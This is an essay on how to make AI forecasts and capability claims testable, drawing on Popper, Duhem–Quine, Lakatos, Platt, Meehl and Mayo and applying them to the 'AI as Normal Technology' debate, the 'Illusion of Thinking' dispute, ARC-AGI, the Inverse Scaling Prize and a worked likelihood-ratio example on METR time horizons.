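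Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that probabilities for such events mean much. They think a sound estimate needs either a record of similar cases, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that estimates of AI risk have neither. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply points out that estimates of the risk of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as more respectable, have no such basis either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the AI estimates any better grounded. Other people can check a forecaster's record on questions that have already been settled, but a good record of predicting elections a year ahead may not carry over to predicting the arrival of superintelligence.

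A median date is also a percentage, because it gives a 50% chance of arrival by then. At the time of the joint statement, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI". This means an AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. Seven months earlier their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. They had always described strong AGI in 2027 as plausible but faster than they expected, so they would not be refuted if it didn't arrive that year, despite the title.

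### Rewriting vague theses

A vague thesis can usually be turned into one that rules something out, at some cost.

The thesis "AI will keep improving as developers scale it up" becomes falsifiable if it is restated as "If a developer trains a model with ten times the compute of any 2026 model and the same method, its error on a fixed set of new texts will be at least 5% lower." But this version doesn't predict what the model will be able to do, which is what people care about. It may also never be tested, since developers change their methods with almost every new model. Dropping "and the same method" would fix that, but then nobody could tell whether an improvement came from the compute or from a better method.

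"AI will spread slowly" is harder to make falsifiable. The essay *My AI Opinions* defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between the arrival of the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them. "The diffusion gap will be longer than ten years" rules out the fast replacement of office workers that many people expect. But observers can't start measuring the gap until they agree that AI could do 90% of the jobs, and they will probably argue about that for years. In the meantime, they can observe only the spread of weaker AI, which doesn't count toward the gap.

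One could instead measure the share of work hours in which people use AI. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite estimated that Americans used generative AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of their work hours in August 2024. A survey could refute the claim that this figure will be below 15% in 2030. The AI Futures Project objects that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. The measure would also miss any job that AI took over completely, because there would be no human hours to count.

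A sceptic's thesis also has to be specific enough to test. "AI will go on failing at simple tasks" could become "At the end of 2029, the best public AI agent will still get the booking wrong on more than 1 in 100 requests for a flight on ordinary airline websites". The flight-booking example comes from Asterisk's joint statement, in which both sides say only that they wouldn't be that surprised if AI still couldn't do this reliably. The sceptic's real concern is the many strange errors that nobody anticipates, and a developer could train an agent intensively on flight bookings and pass the test without making those errors much rarer. Airlines might also redesign their websites for AI agents, which would improve the score without any change in the AI.

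In all these cases the defender can later say that the narrow claim was never the point. It helps to decide in advance how much of the broad thesis should be abandoned if the narrow version fails.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor thought about testing in their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, but left it unclear what would prove them wrong. They offered "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Observation could show that the description or the prediction is false. The prescription, that people should treat AI as a tool they can stay in control of, might turn out to be bad advice, but no observation alone can contradict it.

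"AI as Normal Technology" gives no probabilities, but says it tries to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like normal technology. It also says it has the unusual goal of "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". It is difficult to do both, because a prediction is a proposition, and readers can use it to judge a worldview only if they know how the two are connected.

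In their September 2025 follow-up guide, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the core of the thesis as a causal framework. In this framework, a long chain of causes separates more capable AI from its effects on society, and benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so an AI can't remove them just by improving its own design. They wrote that this made the thesis "almost tautological" in many readers' minds and called it "a very weak claim". They said that anyone who accepts the framework accepts the thesis, whatever the specific impacts turn out to be.

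They also told readers not to judge the thesis by individual model releases. They found it strange that interest in the essay had risen after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's view of the thesis, they argued, because it predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Evidence about those effects should count, and they discuss a good deal of it.

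Whether the core could be false depends on what "deployed" means. In *AI 2027* the decisive early users of AI are the AI laboratories, followed by governments and the military. Suppose a laboratory used an AI only internally, and this changed the world within a year. If internal use counts as deployment, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the effects still came from deployment, and this part of the core would be close to true by definition. If it doesn't count, the case would refute them. Their claim about outside limits has more content, since it rules out a world in which AI gets past regulators, supply shortages and slow institutions mainly by redesigning itself. The guide concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

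### The parts that could fail

The most important testable part of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is its prediction of slow diffusion. They expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades, so such effects within a few years would refute the prediction. But they and the AI Futures Project don't yet agree on how fast AI is spreading now, for example among doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Both figures may be accurate, because "using AI" covers everything from an occasional question to daily reliance. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes out.

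Narayanan and Kapoor's most specific prediction in the original essay is that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both claims have the form "AI will never do X", so one clear defeat for the humans would falsify either claim. Forecasting is easy to test, and researchers already run contests between people and AI on the same questions. Persuasion is testable in principle, but few ethics boards would approve an experiment that seriously harmed the people persuaded.

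The thesis is worded loosely enough to leave some room for disputing a counterexample. "Meaningfully" doesn't specify how large the AI's margin must be. The comparison is with "trained humans", but "particularly" with teams and "especially" with teams that use simple automated tools, so an AI that beat individual forecasters might not settle the matter. The guide adds that better AI will often improve people's own abilities. An AI can hardly outperform a team that is allowed to use it, but the restriction to simple tools prevents this problem as long as everyone follows it.

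The prediction assumes that some events are so random that nobody can forecast them much better than the best people already do. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a limit exists but sees no reason to put it at the human level. It argues that someone using the same reasoning in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, and in 2010 at the level of the best individual forecasters, whom teams with better methods have since beaten. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed number, and that forecasting isn't like chess, where computation gives a machine a decisive advantage. Forecasting contests can settle this empirical disagreement.

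If the prediction about election forecasting failed, that wouldn't refute the thesis. An AI could beat every human election forecaster while hospitals and law firms went on adopting AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A failed prediction counts against a thesis only to the extent that the prediction follows from the thesis, and this one came mainly from a view about human ability.

The closest thing to a falsification criterion for the whole thesis is in Asterisk's joint statement. Both sides agreed that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, roughly by the end of 2035, "the normal technology view has failed and/or is no longer useful". But AI could transform most of the economy by 2032 and still not meet this criterion, because it couldn't do virtually everything people do. Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that people may not know whether AGI has been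 built even after the fact, which would make the criterion hard to apply. Even if it were met, the view might be "no longer useful" without being false.

In the same statement, both sides predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction now looks wrong, because by May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points. Both sides could reply that mathematics isn't a science, or that a model working on a problem people gave it isn't working independently, since the statement defines neither term. Popper's supreme rule was meant to discourage this kind of reply.

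### Comparing worldviews as wholes

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against testing their thesis sentence by sentence. They describe a worldview as a tight bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence, predictions and possibly values, so a critic who reads one sentence in isolation, with different assumptions, will find it silly. The *AI 2027* team kept asking them what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, and saw the lack of an answer as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think dated scenarios make sense only within the *AI 2027* worldview, because they believe the future depends heavily on what people and institutions choose to do.

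Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can derive a prediction from "AI is normal technology" without the assumptions that go with it. They also admit, as vaguer writers do not, that if they are wrong they are likely to be wrong "wholesale". But comparing whole worldviews still requires someone to name, in advance, observations on which their predictions differ. Otherwise each side will interpret whatever happens in its own way, as both already do with surveys of doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to agree, since they have worked with the other side on indicators that could distinguish the two futures.

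The AI Futures Project's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over recursive self-improvement, but it also reports asking them for an estimate of the form "an X% chance of transformative AI by year Y" and not receiving one. It guessed 50 to 100 years from their essay's analogy with the gap between industrialisation and electricity, and wondered whether the real answer might be 25 or 200. The complaint is fair, because the thesis is mainly a claim about speed. A percentage wouldn't have let a single outcome refute the thesis, but it would have shown roughly how surprised Narayanan and Kapoor would be by fast change in, say, 2032.

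Another critic objects to the title. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to expect chief executives to hand most of their big decisions to AI. If "normal" covers that outcome, it is hard to say what outcome it would rule out.

The critics also made claims that could be proved wrong. They expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years of mid-2025, a forecast that will be false if this hasn't happened by mid-2035. They also wrote that "all of these numbers are the lowest they will ever be", referring to AI use among doctors, lawyers and programmers, and one falling survey result would refute that. The two sides hardly differ, though, on whether AI's role in AI research will increase gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to, and the AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, adding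 that an exponential curve is gradual too. A forecast of "gradual" change therefore can't be used to test one view against the other unless it includes a rate.

### The 2026 restatement

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani as they launched a research organisation called STABL. They list four theses: advanced AI is transformative; human and organisational change will set the pace; institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform; and society should rely on many defences against AI risks, of which resilience is the most neglected.

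Most of the empirical content is in the claim about pace, and none of the four claims has a date or a number. The last is mainly a recommendation. The original essay barely discussed self-improvement, but they now want to test claims about it empirically and expect to do so with repeated trials of AI on long, open-ended research.

Medicine is their example of what limits the pace. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients won't benefit much sooner unless testing changes too. They add that the analysis should go on to ask how to make trials faster. That is sensible policy, but it makes the thesis harder to test. The thesis would fit if new drugs still take years to reach patients in 2032, because the bottleneck held, and also if they arrive quickly after a reform of the trial system, because the reform removed the bottleneck.

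The thesis rules out drugs reaching patients much faster while the rules and methods of testing stay the same. To check for that, researchers would have to record how long each stage of testing takes and what the regulations require now, before AI-designed drugs arrive in large numbers.

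## Failed predictions and the assumptions behind them

Turing's forecast failed because of his assumptions about memory and programming, but it took decades of evidence to show this. When a prediction has just failed, people usually disagree about what to blame, and logic alone can't settle the disagreement. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

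### The Duhem–Quine problem

In 1906 Duhem argued that a physicist can never test one hypothesis by itself, because every prediction also relies on theories about the instruments and assumptions about the set-up. In 1951 Quine extended the argument to everything people believe, pointing out that a person can keep any belief, whatever happens, by changing enough of the others.

Tests of AI usually depend on four auxiliary assumptions:

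- The researcher prompted and equipped the model well. With unclear instructions, or too little room to write out its working, a model can fail at something it is able to do.
- The test wasn't in the training data. If it was, the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out.
- The scoring was right. An answer key can contain mistakes, and a scoring program can reject a correct answer because of its format.
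- The task measures the ability named. Skill at logic puzzles, for example, may have little to do with reasoning about anything else.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain model can reason about unfamiliar problems, and predicts that it will solve most of 100 new logic puzzles, but it solves only nine. Leaked questions can't explain the failure, but the thesis could still be true if one of the other three assumptions is false. If the model had solved 90, a sceptic who had predicted failure could have kept their view by blaming leaked questions.

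The researcher can still estimate roughly how much the failure should lower confidence in the thesis. Suppose the researcher began 70% confident in the thesis, and the prediction was certain to fail if the thesis or any of the three assumptions was false. If the researcher was 99% sure that all three assumptions held, confidence in the thesis should drop to about 2%. If the researcher was only 90% sure of each assumption, and the assumptions are independent, there was about a 73% chance that all three held. Confidence in the thesis should then drop only to 39%. A failed prediction is therefore much more informative when someone has checked the assumptions beforehand.

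### Lakatos on repairing a thesis

According to Lakatos, a research programme has a hard core, the central thesis that its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. He wanted to know when it was legitimate to protect the thesis this way.

In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 illustrates the idea with two examples of astronomers repairing a theory. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Ptolemaic astronomers, who believed that the planets circled the Earth, kept adding small extra circles to the planets' paths. The circles accounted for existing observations but didn't predict new ones.

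Lakatos called a research programme progressive if the changes made to it after failed predictions yield new predictions, at least some of which succeed, and degenerating if the changes only explain away the failures.

Scientists can't use the criterion to predict which repair will work. Astronomers later tried the Neptune repair on Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from predictions, and proposed a planet closer to the Sun. Nobody found it, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit by replacing Newton's theory of gravity. Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating programme may recover, so the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that scientists can't use a standard with no time limit to decide when to give up. This is a real weakness, but anyone can still ask someone who has just repaired a thesis what they now expect that they didn't expect before.

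### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

The team chose puzzles because they distrusted ordinary mathematics tests. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics exam than on the 2024 edition, although human competitors did better on the 2025 one, so the older questions may have leaked into the training data. Puzzles also let the team increase the difficulty one step at a time.

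One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times and could write up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and a program checked every move.

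Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the five reasoning models, solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time but began to fail at eight disks. The accuracy of all five models collapsed once the puzzles became hard enough. As they approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

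Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the test. Lawsen's strongest objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the original team had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of output tokens. At about ten tokens a move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution some 82,000, so no model could have written out the longer one. But most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, where a full answer takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models had stopped before reaching their limits. One had written, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

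Small errors adding up could also cause a collapse. Lawsen calculated that a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right will produce a perfect 10,000-token answer about 37% of the time. By the same formula, a model that gets 99.9% of tokens right would produce a perfect eight-disk answer in about 8% of attempts. Measured accuracy would collapse even though the model had become no worse at choosing each move. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

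Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs, and defended the rest. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, which doesn't look like a model stopping to save space. To check whether random choices had caused the errors, they also reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose its most probable next token, and it still collapsed at eight disks.

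Some critics had said that supplying the method for the Tower of Hanoi made no difference because the models already knew it by heart. If so, supplying the method for the less familiar checkers puzzle should have helped, but it didn't when the team tried it.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct, but Lawsen couldn't afford enough trials for reliable statistics. Such a program is also a textbook exercise, so the models may have memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools and programs because they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself. By then the two sides were partly disagreeing about what "reasoning" means.

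Two auxiliary assumptions failed, that the scoring was correct on the larger River Crossing puzzles and that the models had enough room to answer on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Neither error explains why the models failed on smaller puzzles. Apple's repair was modestly progressive, because the new checkers experiment could have contradicted the team's position but didn't. Lawsen's move from real output limits to imagined ones was closer to degenerating, since it came after the real limits had failed to explain the early collapse.

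The puzzle results still support only the narrow claim that these 2025 models couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of moves by hand. Concluding that there are "fundamental barriers" requires assuming that the whole approach shares this limit, which the puzzles didn't test. Less than a year later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier unless that model works quite differently.

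### ARC-AGI and moving goalposts

People accuse a sceptic of moving the goalposts when an AI passes the sceptic's test and the sceptic sets a harder one without changing their conclusion. People often make this accusation about ARC-AGI, a series of tests that began with a theory of intelligence.

The AI researcher François Chollet set out the theory in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. On this definition, a program that has practised a game millions of times may be very skilled at it without being very intelligent. To measure this kind of intelligence, Chollet made 1,000 puzzles out of coloured grids. Each shows a few input grids with their correct outputs, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The puzzles require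 only basic knowledge, such as counting and symmetry, and Chollet kept some of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

Chollet also wrote that if a system reached a human-level score, people could program it with a handful of demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally need human-like intelligence, and its scope would be close to that of human cognition. He called these claims "highly speculative" and said they "may well prove fully incorrect", especially if the puzzles turned out to have shortcuts.

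For five years language models did badly on ARC-AGI, and even GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's new model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, which runs the tests. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public training puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format.

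Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, but wrote that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI" and that o3 wasn't AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. This was a retreat from his 2019 position, when he expected a program that solved ARC at human level to handle roughly the range of tasks humans can. He might have replied that o3 wasn't quite at human level, but that depends on which humans it is compared with. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that the first two people to try the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while online workers in a separate study averaged 64% on a public set. On that public set, o3 scored at least 82.8%.

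Chollet also read o3's ARC result as support for an approach he had suggested in 2019 and still favoured, which was to solve ARC by searching through possible programs. He described o3 as doing this with programs written in ordinary language. But he admitted that he could only speculate about how o3 worked, so the result wasn't strong confirmation.

With this revision, Chollet also predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. OpenAI later released a different version of o3, which scored about 3% at its medium setting, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Typical people averaged 60%. The prediction about o3 was right, but it wasn't very risky, because ARC Prize had designed the new puzzles to be harder for AI.

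ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Chollet had proposed a more interactive format in 2019, long before any model did well on the original test, so he didn't come up with the idea in response to models' success. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that scores on all three tests have risen quickly.

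| Test | Launched | Early score | GPT-6.2 in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3: 0% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | o3 (medium): about 3% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-5.5: 0.43% | 100% |

Smaller teams have caught up too. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. A year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

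The 100% in the last row depends heavily on how testers equip the model. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while an alternative set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model at low effort scores 17.5% with the standard set-up and 98.0% with the alternative. A researcher who had tried only the standard set-up might have concluded that the model couldn't learn new games. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with the standard set-up, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it with 81.2%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard set-up. But people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next, so the alternative is arguably the fairer comparison.

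Before launch, ARC Prize had made a riskier prediction, that AI would keep needing more actions than people to work out a game, even when it could finish one. This follows closely from Chollet's theory, which treats intelligence as efficiency at learning. The prediction failed within six months. With the alternative set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reported the failure itself. It still doesn't call the model AGI, because it considers the games small, predictable and closed-ended. It had also said at launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI.

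An alternative explanation for this progress is that developers prepare for the test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to the puzzles' particular logic. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored about 36% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Evidently a system can reach that score without general intelligence. Chollet seems to have expected preparation to matter. In a forum discussion that includes intenex, another user quotes him as writing in February 2026 that he expected ARC-AGI-3 to last "about one year", and that scores would rise fast once big laboratories targeted it.

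According to gus1365199, the series is progressive because each version specifies in advance what the next missing ability would look like, whereas someone moving the goalposts only adds denials. This is about right for ARC-AGI-2, but Lakatos also required some of the new predictions to succeed, and the most important one about ARC-AGI-3 failed. The assumption that the original puzzles measured general intelligence failed in 2024. Chollet dropped that assumption and kept his definition of intelligence, which was reasonable, but he should get less credit for each further repair of the same kind. The original test lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one year and ARC-AGI-3 about six months.

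ARC-AGI-4 will make it clearer whether ARC Prize has changed its standard for AGI. In 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Faisal reports that the new test, planned for early 2027, will require inventing new ideas. If ordinary people don't find that easy, ARC Prize will have dropped Chollet's criterion.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

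The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money to anyone who could find a task on which language models do worse as they get larger. The organisers suspected that models also pick up bad habits when they learn to predict text, and that larger models learn these habits better. Even one such task would contradict the strongest version of the scaling thesis, that scale improves performance on everything.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how its contest guarded against false results. Entrants each submitted at least 300 questions, with scores for GPT-3 models of several sizes. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one model family. The models tested varied in training compute by a factor of up to 100,000. The organisers also paid people to answer a sample of questions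 from every winning task, and their answers matched the key at least 98% of the time. Apple's team would have benefited from a similar check on River Crossing.

Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. None won the $100,000 grand prize or a second prize, because none showed convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world.

In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt gives ten solved examples, in which every good bet happens to win and every bad bet loses, followed by a bad bet that won. Small models score about as well as chance, while larger models follow the pattern in the examples and wrongly answer that the bet was a good decision. In another, Memo Trap, the model has to write a famous quotation with a different ending, and larger models are more likely to write the familiar ending instead.

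In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google (2022) then tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much compute as the largest in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and still got worse on four. The first version of the paper used modified prompts, which left the cause in doubt, but the researchers later repeated the tests with the contest's exact wording.

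Wei and colleagues suggested that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the distractor task, such as matching the pattern of wins in the betting examples, and scores worse than guessing. A large enough model ignores the distractor and does the real task. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4.

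If this explanation is right, showing a model one correctly solved example should help it recognise the real task. Wei and colleagues tried this on the four tasks where performance still got worse, and the trend became U-shaped or flat on all four. This new prediction succeeded, but it was not very surprising, because examples often help models anyway. They called their explanation speculative and didn't test the mechanism directly.

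Other evidence fits it less well. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by probable cause, and thought that tasks with distractors or misleading examples were most likely to reverse. In Google's results, scores rose with the largest model on both tasks with misleading examples, but on only two of the four distractor tasks. Scores also rose on only two of the four tasks in which memorised text gets in the way. Some of the recoveries were incomplete. On Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. On a task about ignoring instructions hidden in a text, some models improved with size at first and then got worse.

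Researchers have since found similar effects elsewhere. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) applies the prize's idea to the time a model spends reasoning, and presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. The prize itself did not cover this, so the inverse-scaling programme has been progressive in its own right. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger models do worse, making up about 4% to 11% of each benchmark. Limiting the length of answers reverses the ranking, so the larger models' failure on these problems may have been due to prompting. An effect also tends to look larger than it is when researchers measure it on problems they selected because they show it.

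The original contest's failed assumption was that a trend across the models tested would continue in larger ones. Optimists make the same assumption when they extend a rising curve. The organisers' more modest claim, that scale alone can make models worse at some tasks over some range, is still true. Judged by the single-example experiment, the distractor explanation was a progressive repair. But "a large enough model will ignore the distractor" can't be refuted unless someone says how large, and McKenzie and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to predict the size needed for a given task.

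## Tests that tell rival theses apart

A thesis gains little support from passing a test that its rivals would also pass. Suppose one researcher thinks AI improves mainly because developers use more compute, and another thinks it improves mainly because they find better training methods. Both expect next year's models to beat this year's on most benchmarks, so that result wouldn't show who is right. They would learn more if a laboratory tried the current method with ten times the compute, tried a newer method with the current compute, and compared the gains.

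### Strong inference

In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt asked in the journal *Science* why some fields, such as molecular biology, moved so much faster than others. He credited a routine he called strong inference. A researcher lists several hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, and runs it carefully enough to get a clear result. The researcher then repeats the process with finer versions of the hypotheses that remain. Platt took the practice of working on several hypotheses at once from Chamberlin and added the requirement that each experiment exclude at least one. *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* attributes the article's appeal to young scientists to its claim that great science is a skill people can learn.

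The benchmark gains of 2025 might have come from letting models reason for longer, from better training, or from test questions that leaked into the training data. If scores held up on newly written questions of the same difficulty, leaks could not be the main explanation. Researchers could then limit how long each model may reason and see how much of the gain remained.

Critics have said that Platt idealised the fields he admired. His method also works less well when several causes operate together, as they did in forming the Great Lakes basins, because no experiment will then exclude any of them.

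### Risky predictions

In 1967 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that his field tested its theories less rigorously than physics did. A physical theory usually predicts a number, so more precise measurements make the test harder to pass. A psychological theory often predicts only that one group will score higher than another, and more precise experiments make that prediction easier to confirm. Almost any two groups differ slightly, so with enough subjects a researcher is nearly certain to find a difference, and it will be in the predicted direction about half the time even if the theory is worthless.

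Meehl later gave the example of a climate theory that correctly predicts some rain in April, which would impress nobody. People would take the theory seriously if it correctly named the seven days on which rain fell, because without the theory that would be an extraordinary coincidence.

Predicting that AI will be better next year is as safe as predicting some rain in April. Gwern predicted an exact figure for the error of a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, which is much closer to what Meehl wanted, since the true figure could easily have been higher or lower. Meehl thought a near miss on a risky prediction could count for more than a hit on a safe one, and that a record of such successes gives scientists a good reason to repair a theory when it fails.

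### Severe tests

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the result and would probably have failed had it been false. Agreement is poor evidence if the method had little chance of finding a flaw in the claim.

One of her examples is a traveller who steps on several scales before and after a trip. The scales agree, they register the right increase when the traveller holds objects of known weight, and after the trip they all show a gain of several pounds. Scales that work on known weights would very probably have shown no gain if there had been none, so the traveller has little reason to insist that they all went wrong at once. AI evaluators can check their tests in a similar way. Before concluding that a model lacks a dangerous skill, they can train another model to have the skill and see whether the test detects it.

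A test's severity also depends on what else the researcher tried. Suppose someone runs 20 benchmarks and reports only the one that supports their thesis. If each benchmark had an independent 5% chance of supporting the thesis by luck, there was about a 64% chance that at least one would.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayesian statisticians measure evidence by comparing how probable a result is under each of two theses. For a result E and theses H₁ and H₂:

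likelihood ratio = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

P(E | H₁) means the probability of E if H₁ is true. A ratio of 1 means that the result doesn't help to choose between the two theses. To update, multiply the odds on H₁ against H₂ by the ratio:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

If the likelihood ratio is 4, someone who thought the two theses equally likely should now give the one the evidence favors odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone who started at 10% should move to about 31%. They still disagree about how likely the thesis is, but they can agree on how strong the evidence was.

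### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, but its numbers are close to real ones. METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025. It also estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023.

Suppose the longest time horizon of any public model was exactly 5 hours in November 2025. Three people predict what it will be twelve months later. One expects no growth, one expects it to double every seven months, and one expects it to double every four months. Suppose the measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one doubling, so that about two-thirds of measurements fall between half and twice the true value.

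Twelve months later, the measured time horizon is 27 hours, which is 2.43 doublings above 5 hours. If a prediction misses by d doublings, its relative likelihood is e^(−d²/2), which equals 1 for a perfect prediction.

| Thesis | Predicted time horizon | Miss, in doublings | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5 hours | 2.43 | 0.052 |
| 7-month doubling | 16 hours | 0.72 | 0.772 |
| 4-month doubling | 40 hours | 0.57 | 0.851 |

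The likelihood ratio is about 16 to 1 for 4-month doubling over a plateau, but only about 1.1 to 1 for 4-month doubling over 7-month doubling. Someone who began by giving each thesis a one-third chance should now give the plateau 3%, 7-month doubling 46% and 4-month doubling 51%. The large increase therefore supports the prediction of 16 hours almost as well as the prediction of 40.

The result couldn't separate the two growth rates well because their predictions were too close. After 12 months, doubling every 4 months gives 3 doublings and doubling every 7 months gives 1.7. That gap of 1.3 doublings is not much larger than the measurement error. After 24 months, the gap is 2.6 doublings.

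If g is the gap divided by the error, the median likelihood ratio in favour of the true growth rate is e^(g²/2). This is about 2 after 12 months and about 27 after 24. The chance that the measurement favours the wrong growth rate falls from about 26% to 10%. A test after only six months would have been nearly useless, with a median ratio of 1.2.

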